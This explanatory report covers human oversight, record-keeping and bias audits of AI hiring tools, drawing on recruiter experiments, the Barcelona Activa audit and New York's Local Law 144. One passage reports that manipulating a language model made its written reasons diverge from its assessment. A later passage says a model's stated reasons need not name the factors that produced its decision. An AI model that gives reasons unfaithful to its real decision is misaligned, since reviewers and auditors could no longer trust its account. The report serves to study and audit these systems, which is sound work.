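Professionals followed recommendations much less closely in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, described by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. The HR half had to hire people to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. The applicants were real people who had already done the sums. Each HR professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, with their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview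 score, and chose one from each pair. The researchers paid them according to how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved.

A third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received grades from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest received grades from a "fair" AI that left out both characteristics. The researchers told participants which AI they had, warned users of the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and showed how each characteristic affected the grade.

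None of this made participants follow the fair AI more than the generic one, and they mostly ignored both. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

The generic AI still changed whom professionals chose. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led professionals to discriminate against Italians. So reviewers can ignore most of a system's useful advice and still adopt some of its bias.

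Differences between the tasks may explain why these results look inconsistent with those of Wilson and colleagues. Wilson's participants had almost nothing except the recommendation to distinguish four equally good candidates. The professionals saw large differences between applicants, and the researchers had asked them to state their own preferences beforehand. People probably rely on advice more when they have no strong view of their own. If so, reviewers are most likely to follow the system when candidates are closely matched, and in those cases a bias can decide the outcome without producing an obviously bad choice.

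### Recruiters who can look beyond the list

Human oversight improved outcomes at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that its recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works at Jobindex. For each vacancy, the recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 20 people. The software first offers them 100 recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. The search results hide names, photos and gender.

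Kaya and Bogers compared how often Jobindex contacted women and men in the database, using the impact ratio.

| How candidates were chosen | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---:|
| Software alone, if Jobindex contacted its top recommendations automatically | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the recommendations, all candidates | 0.85 |
| Their picks from the recommended list | 0.79 |
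| Their picks from their own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

The candidates recruiters chose from the recommended list were more balanced than the list itself, but the recruiters' own searches did more to improve the balance. They could search because they had access to the whole database, unlike a reviewer who sees only a shortlist.

Kaya and Bogers's suggestion that seeing the recommendations improved the later searches is less certain. Recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed. The recommendations were already slightly more balanced for the vacancies where they used it (0.71) than for all vacancies (0.70). The difference between 0.85 and 0.81 is small enough that the choice of vacancies could explain at least part of it. Kaya and Bogers also give this difference as 0.063 in the text, although the averages they report differ by only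 0.041.

The ratio doesn't show whether recruiters chose better people. It compares everyone in the database, including people unqualified for the vacancy, so a low figure can partly reflect how many women work in each trade. Jobindex rarely learns whom its clients hire, but it does know whether the people contacted responded positively. Vacancies with more balanced lists had a very slightly higher share of positive responses, so the extra balance didn't seem to put candidates off.

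### When overrides make selection worse

Overrides can change the quality of the people hired as well as the gender balance. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), the working-paper version of the 2018 study mentioned earlier, examined 15 companies that hired for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The companies introduced an online test whose algorithm rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers were supposed to consider the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

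The test contained useful information. According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary of the research, testing increased the average time new hires stayed in the job by about 15%. This mattered to the companies because the typical worker left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training.

The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a higher-rated applicant went unhired. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with hires who left sooner, even when the researchers compared managers with similar applicant pools. If managers had made exceptions only when they noticed something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers. In the companies that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays to get faster workers.

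The data cover about 91,000 people hired by 445 managers after testing began, far more than any of the experiments. But nobody randomly assigned managers to make more or fewer exceptions. The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so if a green applicant turned a job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, it looked like an exception even though the manager had followed the test. The result is also an average over managers, so some exceptions may have been right. Still, it means that an employer shouldn't treat frequent overrides as proof of good oversight.

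Dell'Acqua's experiment, from around 2022, can show the effect of overrides more directly because he knew the right answers. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job and told them to judge only mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he could compare each decision with a test score. The recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

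Each recruiter was randomly assigned either no AI or one of three AIs, and those with an AI were told roughly how often it was right. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback on each decision. The table shows approximate results for the remaining 32, leaving out recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI recommendations | Followed by recruiters | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
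|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Right more than 99% of the time | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with the better of the two imperfect AIs "fell asleep at the wheel" and did worse. They clearly spent less time on each application, but the one-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). His conclusion about accuracy depends on a second measure that also includes the recruiters' confidence, and on that measure the difference was borderline (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

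The recruiters' overrides are more informative than that comparison. With the AI that was right 85% of the time, recruiters overrode about 26% of its recommendations and were right in about 74.4% of cases. This gives two equations:

0.85F + 0.15H = 0.261

0.85(1 − F) + 0.15H = 0.744

Solving them gives H ≈ 0.52 and F ≈ 0.22, so d′ is about 0.8. In 100 applications, the recruiters corrected about eight of the AI's 15 mistakes and overturned about 18 of its 85 correct answers. This lowered accuracy from 85% to 74%, even though the recruiters could tell good advice from bad to some extent.

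The same calculation for the weaker AI suggests that recruiters caught 24 of its 25 mistakes, which looks too good for people who were right only 72% of the time on their own, so these estimates are rough. The overall loss with the better AI doesn't depend on them, because it follows from the two accuracy figures.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes the same point about the loss and argues that employers should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He also doubts that the difference between the two imperfect AIs would replicate. The recruiters' instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figures: one AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the figures.

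His proposal makes sense when the AI has a known accuracy and the employer wants to predict one measurable outcome. Employers seldom meet either condition. Reviewers are also more useful when they have evidence that the system lacks. The recruiter who opens the original CV and finds the missing line about SQL has better data than the model, so she doesn't need to be better at prediction.

### What remedies have achieved

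Employers could try to help reviewers catch mistakes by explaining the system's outputs, training reviewers, asking for their judgement before showing them the score, holding them accountable, or giving them more time. The hiring experiments isolate the effect of only a few of these measures.

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, everyone who received AI advice also saw an explanation of how each characteristic contributed to the grade. The explanations didn't lead people to prefer the fair AI, but no group received AI advice without them, so we can't tell whether they helped at all. Wilson and colleagues cite research on other tasks in which explanations sometimes reduced over-reliance and helped more when the task was difficult. Explanations backfired for several groups of HR managers in Kalff and Simbeck's experiment.

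Roy and colleagues found that attempts to manipulate a language model could make its written reasons inconsistent with its assessment, even when the final decision stayed the same. A reviewer who finds the reasons convincing hasn't necessarily checked the decision. Comparing each stated reason with the CV would be a better check.

Screen layout can also affect what reviewers examine. Law, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias*, asked 16 people to audit fictitious models that rated employees' performance. One version of the software listed only the measures it had flagged as possible bias, with the others a click away, while another showed every measure and highlighted the flagged ones. Participants often wanted to investigate measures that the software hadn't flagged, but they gave these less consideration when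 using the list. The study was small, and its participants were recruited for their knowledge of machine learning, so HR staff might behave differently. Still, it suggests that putting rejected applicants behind an extra click will reduce the attention they get.

There is only weak evidence that training helps. Wilson and colleagues had half their participants take an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and half afterwards. The test is a timed sorting task, meant here to measure how readily someone associates racial groups with high or low status. Some companies use similar tests in bias training. Taking the test first shifted choices about 13 percentage points away from stereotypes. For well-paid jobs, for instance, those who took it first were more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates.

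The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The reported effect also concerned which groups people favoured for which jobs, not how closely they followed the AI. Participants may have stereotyped a little less without getting better at resisting a biased recommendation. An employer shouldn't expect this kind of training to help with a parsing error.

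Telling reviewers how good the system is can change how often they follow it. Dell'Acqua's recruiters followed an AI with 85% accuracy much more often than one with 75%, although practice with feedback may have contributed as much as the description did. Such information can move a reviewer's criterion, but she still needs to recognise which outputs are wrong. Feedback might teach her that, but all of Dell'Acqua's recruiters had the same 12 practice cases, so we can't tell from his experiment how much they learned from them.

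None of these experiments tests having reviewers record a judgement before they see the same candidate's score. Wilson's participants made their first choice without AI, but then moved on to other candidates. The idea is still attractive, because a reviewer who has already written "meets all requirements" will notice a score of 42. The employer would also have a record of what she thought before the system could influence her. But this adds reading time, and it may encourage reviewers to defend their first impression even when the system is right. An employer that tries it should measure F as well as H.

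Ways to hold reviewers accountable have been proposed more often than tested. The professionals interviewed after the Joint Research Centre's experiment said they needed clearer guidance on when to override the system and feedback on whether decisions had been correct. They also tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. A longer report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends guidelines for overrides, a way for reviewers to justify them, and data on each reviewer's performance and biases. These suggestions are sensible, but the experiment didn't test them. If reviewers have to justify only their overrides, accepting the system's output becomes easier than overriding it, so it might be better to ask for reasons on a random sample of accepted outputs too.

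The evidence on workload is indirect. Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy during busy periods. Kaya and Bogers think this explains why gender balance varied from month to month, but they didn't test it. Candidates whom recruiters had contacted were more balanced by gender than candidates whose details recruiters had only seen in a list. This fits the idea that closer attention improves gender balance, but doesn't prove it.

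Extra time doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent about 10 seconds longer per application with the weaker AI than without any AI. Their accuracy rose by only three points, and the AI's advice could account for some or all of that gain. Over 1,000 applications, the extra time would add up to nearly three hours. Employers might get more from spending those hours on a sample of rejected applications than from spreading them evenly across all applications.

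Changing the recommendations had a clearer effect than most attempts to change the reviewers. The Joint Research Centre's professionals stopped favouring one gender when the AI left gender out, even though they followed its advice only weakly. Leaving gender out didn't remove their bias over nationality, and it made the AI less accurate at predicting who would do well. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Aylin Caliskan, one of Wilson's co-authors, says that people who use these systems shouldn't bear all the responsibility and that the scientists who build them need to reduce the systems' biases.

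## Records and audits of deployed hiring systems

By the time a rejected applicant complains, the reviewer may have forgotten the application and the vendor may have replaced the model. The employer can then establish what happened only from records it made at the time of the decision.

### Reconstructing one rejection

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, propose a way to decide what those records should contain, based on how courts review decisions by public bodies under English administrative law. Courts mostly review how an official made a decision rather than whether it was right. They ask whether the official considered everything relevant, ignored everything irrelevant, and decided personally instead of leaving the decision entirely to someone else. A judge can answer these questions without knowing how the official's mind works. Cobbe and colleagues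 argue that an outsider can review much of an automated decision in the same way, without understanding how the model works internally.

Their framework has four stages, each with its own steps. The examples in the last column apply it to hiring.

| Stage | Steps | A useful record in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | Why the employer bought the tool, and what the contract lets it inspect |
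| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | Which past applicants the vendor used, and what counted as success |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | What happened to each application |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Who examined the records, what they found and what changed |

A single applicant depends mostly on the decision-making stage. For the software engineer whose CV lost its line about SQL, a full decision record might look like this:

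| Part of the record | Entry | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Input as received | The uploaded CV, unchanged | Did the CV mention SQL? |
| Input as processed | The parsed fields, without SQL | Did the parser lose anything? |
| Criteria | The job requirements in force that day | Did the job need SQL? |
| Versions | Parser, model and full text of the prompt | Who else went through the same versions? |
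| Settings | Cutoff of 60, sampling settings | Did the employer apply its own rule? |
| Output | Score of 42, the model's stated reasons, the time | Does each reason match the CV? |
| What the reviewer saw | Her name, the fields and score on her screen | Could she have noticed the missing line? |
| What she did and why | Confirmed the rejection: "no SQL" | Did she add any judgement of her own? |
| Consequence | Rejection email, with the time | When did the decision take effect? |

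With this record, an outsider could find the fault in a few minutes. SQL appears in the CV but not in the parsed fields, which were all the reviewer saw. If the employer had stored only those fields and the score, the outsider would conclude that the engineer didn't know SQL and that the rejection was correct. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can mislead people about where a problem lies in this way.

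They also want organisations to record what people do, since this often differs from the written procedure. An employer's manual might tell recruiters to read every rejected CV, but a log showing that a recruiter had the file open for six seconds is better evidence of what she did.

The record of a hiring decision should include a copy of the applicant's profile rather than a link, because the applicant may update the profile later. It should also include the full text of the prompt, because someone may edit the text without changing the prompt's name. The vendor may add instructions that the employer never sees, so the employer has to get the vendor to store those or hand them over.

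Keeping every record takes up storage, puts more personal information at risk, and can leave an investigator with too much to read. Cobbe and colleagues instead suggest keeping what the likely readers will need, in a form they can understand, and logging who opens it. They don't test their framework on a working system, and they leave the exact contents of a record to each organisation, though employment and AI laws set minimum retention periods.

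### Why a second run may give a different answer

The obvious way to check a record is to run the same application through the same system again. This works best for deterministic predictive models, which always produce the same output from the same input. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, pymetrics ran 1,000 past applicants through 495 of its models. Even with deterministic models and a cooperative vendor, about 6% of the applicants (61) got no results, because the company had changed its infrastructure over the years.

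A large language model is harder to re-run. It writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest token. If pᵢ is the probability of token i at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is:

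pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose the model gives "reject" a probability of 0.6 and "shortlist" a probability of 0.4. At a temperature of 1, two runs on the same CV will disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. At 0.2, the probability of "reject" rises to about 0.88, and two runs will disagree about 21% of the time. As the temperature approaches 0, the software always picks "reject".

Even a temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer twice. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A server that handles many requests together may add numbers in a different order when it is busy. This changes which token the model picks only when two tokens are almost equally likely, but one different word early in an answer can change everything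 after it. The vendor may also have changed the model without changing its name, or withdrawn it.

A new run therefore can't prove what the system did in March, so the employer needs the stored output. Repeated runs can still show how consistently the model reaches the same decision. If it rejects the engineer in 11 runs out of 20, the original rejection was close to chance. It is better to run stability tests and learn this before launch.

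### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An employer that stores a language model's written reasons instead of these records may not have a faithful account of the decision, meaning one that names the factors that produced it. The model generates its reasons in the same way as the rest of its answer, and nothing in how it works guarantees that they are faithful.

If the prompt asks for the decision before the reasons, the reasons can't have caused the decision, because the model hadn't written them yet. Reasons written first can influence the decision, but it may also depend on something they leave out, such as the applicant's name or a career break.

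If the reason given for rejecting an engineer is "no SQL experience", an auditor can check the CV to see whether it is true. To find out whether it made a difference, she needs to run an experiment. She adds a line showing SQL experience, changes nothing else, and runs both versions many times. If the model rejects the engineer in 18 out of 20 runs without SQL and 17 out of 20 with it, the lack of SQL did not decide the outcome.

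The auditor can do this experiment only if she can still run the model, and it tests only the factors she thinks of changing. If the real cause is the CV's layout and she never varies it, she will learn that the stated reason is wrong but not what the right one is.

A reviewer's stated reasons may not be her real ones either. She may write "no SQL" when the score of 42 swayed her. According to Cobbe and colleagues, English administrative law imposes no general duty to give reasons, and courts that do receive reasons mostly use them as a clue to how the official made the decision. An employer can use a model's reasons in the same way.

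### What an auditor can learn from different kinds of access

How much an auditor can find out depends on what the employer and vendor let her see.

| Access | What she can establish | What she still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with applicants' groups | Selection rates and impact ratios | Whether the parser, model, cutoff or reviewer caused a gap |
| Permission to submit test applications | Whether changing one detail changes the output | What happened to real applicants |
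| Logs of real decisions | Which version, input and person were involved, and who else was affected | Why the model gave a particular score |
| The model, its training data and the staff | What the model learned to predict, and how people really use it | Whether rejected applicants would have done the job well |

Even an auditor with complete access cannot check how well rejected applicants would have done the job, because nobody observed them doing it. The auditor can only have someone assess their applications again.

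*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) cites Casper and colleagues, who argue that a rigorous audit requires more than running a system and looking at its outputs. They want auditors to also see the inside of the model, how people developed it and how an organisation uses it. That seems right for finding the causes of a problem, but outputs can be enough to detect one if they have the right labels. For example, knowing which job each applicant applied for can matter more than seeing the model's code.

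### The Barcelona Activa audit

Galdón-Clavell had the employer side's cooperation but not the vendor's. She audited Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, which matches registered jobseekers with vacancies. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and send shortlists to employers. The data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

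She divided the process into seven stages and looked for the records of each one.

| Stage | What happens | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer sends the requirements and conditions | Any documented check for discriminatory requirements |
| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes over the vacancy | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. Keywords | The analyst turns the requirements into search terms | The search terms |
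| 4. Search | TalentClue matches and ranks profiles | The matching logic, and the filters the analyst used |
| 5. Results | TalentClue returns the matching profiles | Who didn't appear |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst chooses among the profiles | Reasons for including or leaving out a candidate |
| 7. Handoff | The employer interviews and decides | Systematic data on the outcome |

A candidate who never appeared in a search couldn't find out why, because the analyst's keywords were gone and nobody had a list of the people the search left out. TalentClue didn't give Barcelona Activa or the auditors its matching rules, its weights or the results of any fairness tests. The platform also let analysts filter by sex and age, and no record shows whether they did.

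Men and women were hired at about the same rate. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant and gives an impact ratio of about 0.93. The shortlists showed a different pattern when Galdón-Clavell separated the vacancies by salary and working hours.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
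|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The mid-salary and full-time ratios are below the customary 0.8, and both gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The vacancies matched with women also had a lower average minimum salary, €16,492 compared with €17,639 for men. The average was lower for women in 15 of the 20 sectors. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men.

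People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but the data included no candidates in that age group. The system may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them while preparing the data. Nobody could tell which, and that is itself a record-keeping failure.

The hiring figures, which show equal outcomes for men and women, are the weakest part of the data because Barcelona Activa didn't systematically learn what employers did with its shortlists. Galdón-Clavell writes that a simple audit of total selection rates would have passed the system. This is true of hiring but not of the earlier shortlisting step, where her own yearly figures show an overall gap between men and women.

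The three salary bands must also leave out many entries, presumably those with no stated salary, because 11.89% of men reached a shortlist across all vacancies, a higher share than in any of the bands.

Some results for smaller groups are less reliable than they look. Of 285 non-binary candidates, 10 (3.51%) reached a shortlist and none went forward to an employer. But even Spanish candidates went forward only about 0.5% of the time. At that rate, we would expect one or two of the 285 to go forward, so getting none is not surprising. The paper also reports that 0.077% of non-EU candidates went forward and that this group had 242 members. These figures are inconsistent, because one person out of 242 would be 0.4%.

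Above all, the audit can't show what caused the gaps. The data contain no qualifications, skills, work experience or keywords for comparing analysts, and 24% of records lack the candidate's gender. The mid-salary gap could come from the candidates' backgrounds, the platform, the analysts or a mixture, and Galdón-Clavell says the data can't separate these. If the agency had stored search terms and results, an auditor could at least have checked whether women dropped out before or after an analyst saw their profiles.

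### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion to obtain a "bias audit" from an independent auditor no more than a year before using the tool, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the tool. The city enacted the law in December 2021 and its rule took effect on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law.

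The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that selects people, the ratios are based on selection rates. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, giving women an impact ratio of 0.8.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This measure can miss disparities in how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 top scorers and 15 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33.

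The law doesn't require any particular result. An employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although it might then face a lawsuit under other discrimination laws. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Who published an audit

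In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

Wright and colleagues found no audit for 95% of employers, but they explain that nobody can know how many of these employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer ignored the law, falls outside it, or uses no such tool. The researchers call this "null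 compliance". When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

An employer's honest belief that its recruiters give a score little weight is not very reliable. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, even people who thought the AI's recommendations were poor sometimes followed them.

The students looked only at employers that tend to hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, and they didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers send directly to applicants. Still, few jobseekers will find an audit that trained students can't find in half an hour.

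The published audits looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios across 13 reports below 0.8. Employers with bad results may have kept them private. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer that withholds an audit risks a fine of $500 to $1,500 per day, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

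### What the audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work at the American Civil Liberties Union, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits.

This result is compatible with finding nine low ratios out of 386, although it sounds much worse. The earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of all ratios are low and they are scattered at random, about half of reports that size will contain at least one. The same evidence could therefore be reported to an employer as "97.7% of ratios passed" or "half of audits found a low ratio."

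A bigger problem is that readers can learn little from many of the audits about the employer that published them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, or use artificial test data when there isn't enough real data. About 75% of the reports used real data and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell which kind the rest used. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such scores are fair to every group on average, whatever the tool does. In 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't identify the job the tool was screening for.

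Some auditors also got the formula wrong or interpreted it differently. The formula divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group, so no ratio can be above 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that was.

Missing information about applicants affected 83% of the audits. To see how much it could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rate a group could have had if all the unknown applicants belonged to it. For a group with a known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x applicants of unknown group, the limits are:

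s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

In the earlier example, the tool advanced 40 of 100 women. That result could change if the pool also included 50 applicants of unknown sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 150 = 0.27, and its ratio to the men's rate of 0.50 would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If they were all women and the tool advanced them all, the women's rate would be 90 / 150 = 0.60, higher than the men's.

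By this method, 70% of the true ratios could have been below 0.8. The method relies on an extreme assumption, as Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge. When they assumed instead that applicants whose group was unknown were spread across groups in the same proportions as the others, the figure fell to 28%. An employer can narrow the range by getting more applicants to state their group, which costs much less than a better audit.

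### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that DCWP had found few problems when it checked 32 companies that had published audits. The Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving matters such as the independence of the companies' auditors and the data used.

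DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, most of their complaints never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including more thorough reviews of published audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. Applicants usually can't tell that a tool has screened them, so relying on complaints misses most of the important violations.

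Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. They have a commercial interest in stricter enforcement, but their account of the review is consistent with DLA Piper's.

### When averages hide a problem

An employer can obtain, pass and publish an audit and still use a hiring tool that puts one group at a disadvantage. Dunham (2026), in the June article *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reported on a Stanford study that showed this. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, the study, used data from the assessment company pymetrics on about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

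Applicants to these positions played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each position, a model compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees and recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. On average, the models recommended 58% of applicants.

Taken together, the tool's recommendations look acceptable. It recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.90 (52.5 / 58.3). The company's published research had reached a similar conclusion.

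The researchers then examined each position separately, as American discrimination guidelines do. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. For two groups with selection rates s₁ and s₂ and sizes n₁ and n₂, where p is the selection rate of both groups combined, the test is:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

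A difference counts as significant if z is at least 1.96 in either direction. In the earlier example, where 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women advanced, z is 1.79, so the gap could well be due to chance. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, z is 5.7.

About 10.6% of positions had adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. These figures are corrected for testing hundreds of positions, some of which would look unfair by chance. Without the correction, the figures would be 17.6% and 8.5%.

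Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains the difference with an imaginary tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. Invented numbers make the point clearer:

| Position | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 |
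| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Neither employer's process passes on its own, but the vendor's audit, which combines their data, gives a perfect result. The researchers note that auditors following New York's guidance on Local Law 144 would apparently merge the data this way.

In their summaries of the study, Stanford HAI and Dunham both mistakenly report that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions with adverse impact against them. In the paper, 26% is the share of applications, and the share of applicants is 31%. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group in those positions, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

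The paper doesn't show that the tool rejected better candidates, because the researchers had no data on how good the applicants were or whether the games predict job performance. Adverse impact can prompt an investigation under American law, but it doesn't prove that an employer acted illegally. About 60% of applicants hadn't stated their race. Game-based tests from 2018 to 2022 may behave differently from the language models that now read CVs.

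The researchers also do not know what caused the gaps, according to one of them, Dan Jurafsky, in an article from Stanford University (2026). He adds that nobody can fix a disparity without knowing its cause. The researchers had a very large set of outputs and could have the models re-run, but this was only enough to find the gaps.

The study also found that rejections tended to fall repeatedly on the same applicants, which an audit of a single employer could not have shown. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, only about 3% would have been rejected from all four. The researchers also ran the comparison using each position's own rejection rate and still found more repeated rejections than independent decisions would produce. One likely reason is that pymetrics reused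 an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so one poor result could count against an applicant at several employers.

### Monitoring after launch

An audit describes a system at one time, and both the system and its applicants change. In Barcelona, the gap between the shares of men and women who were shortlisted fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. But the overall share of candidates shortlisted also fell, from about 18% to 9%, and halving both rates would alone have halved the gap. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the impact ratio (the lower rate divided by the higher) rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. This is a real improvement, though smaller than it looks in percentage points, and Galdón-Clavell couldn't tell what caused it.

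She recommends that employers monitor such figures continuously, with limits that trigger a review, and keep independent audits as well. She founded and heads Eticas, an auditing firm. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that Eticas built to automate Local Law 144 audits, so the firm stands to gain if employers follow such advice. The advice is still reasonable, because an employer that audits once a year could use a faulty update for eleven months before the next audit.

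Frequent monitoring is difficult when few people apply. If 50 men and 50 women apply each month and a fair system advances 40% of each group on average, chance alone will push the impact ratio below 0.8 in roughly a third of months. An employer that investigates every time will soon stop taking low ratios seriously. It should combine several months of data before judging the ratio, and look at each job separately only where there are enough applicants.

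Other figures give a quicker warning. If the share of CVs with no parsed skills jumps from 2% to 9% in the week after an update, the parser has probably broken, and the employer can see this without knowing the applicants' sex or race. The employer should record the date of every change to the model, prompt or cutoff alongside these figures. Gerchick and colleagues tried to compare audits of the same tools from 2023 and 2024, but without version numbers they couldn't tell whether a different result meant the tool had changed.

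### Sampling the rejected files

Impact ratios don't measure mistakes that affect all groups equally. A parser that garbles one CV in ten, regardless of who wrote it, leaves every ratio at 1. Someone has to read rejected applications to find such mistakes.

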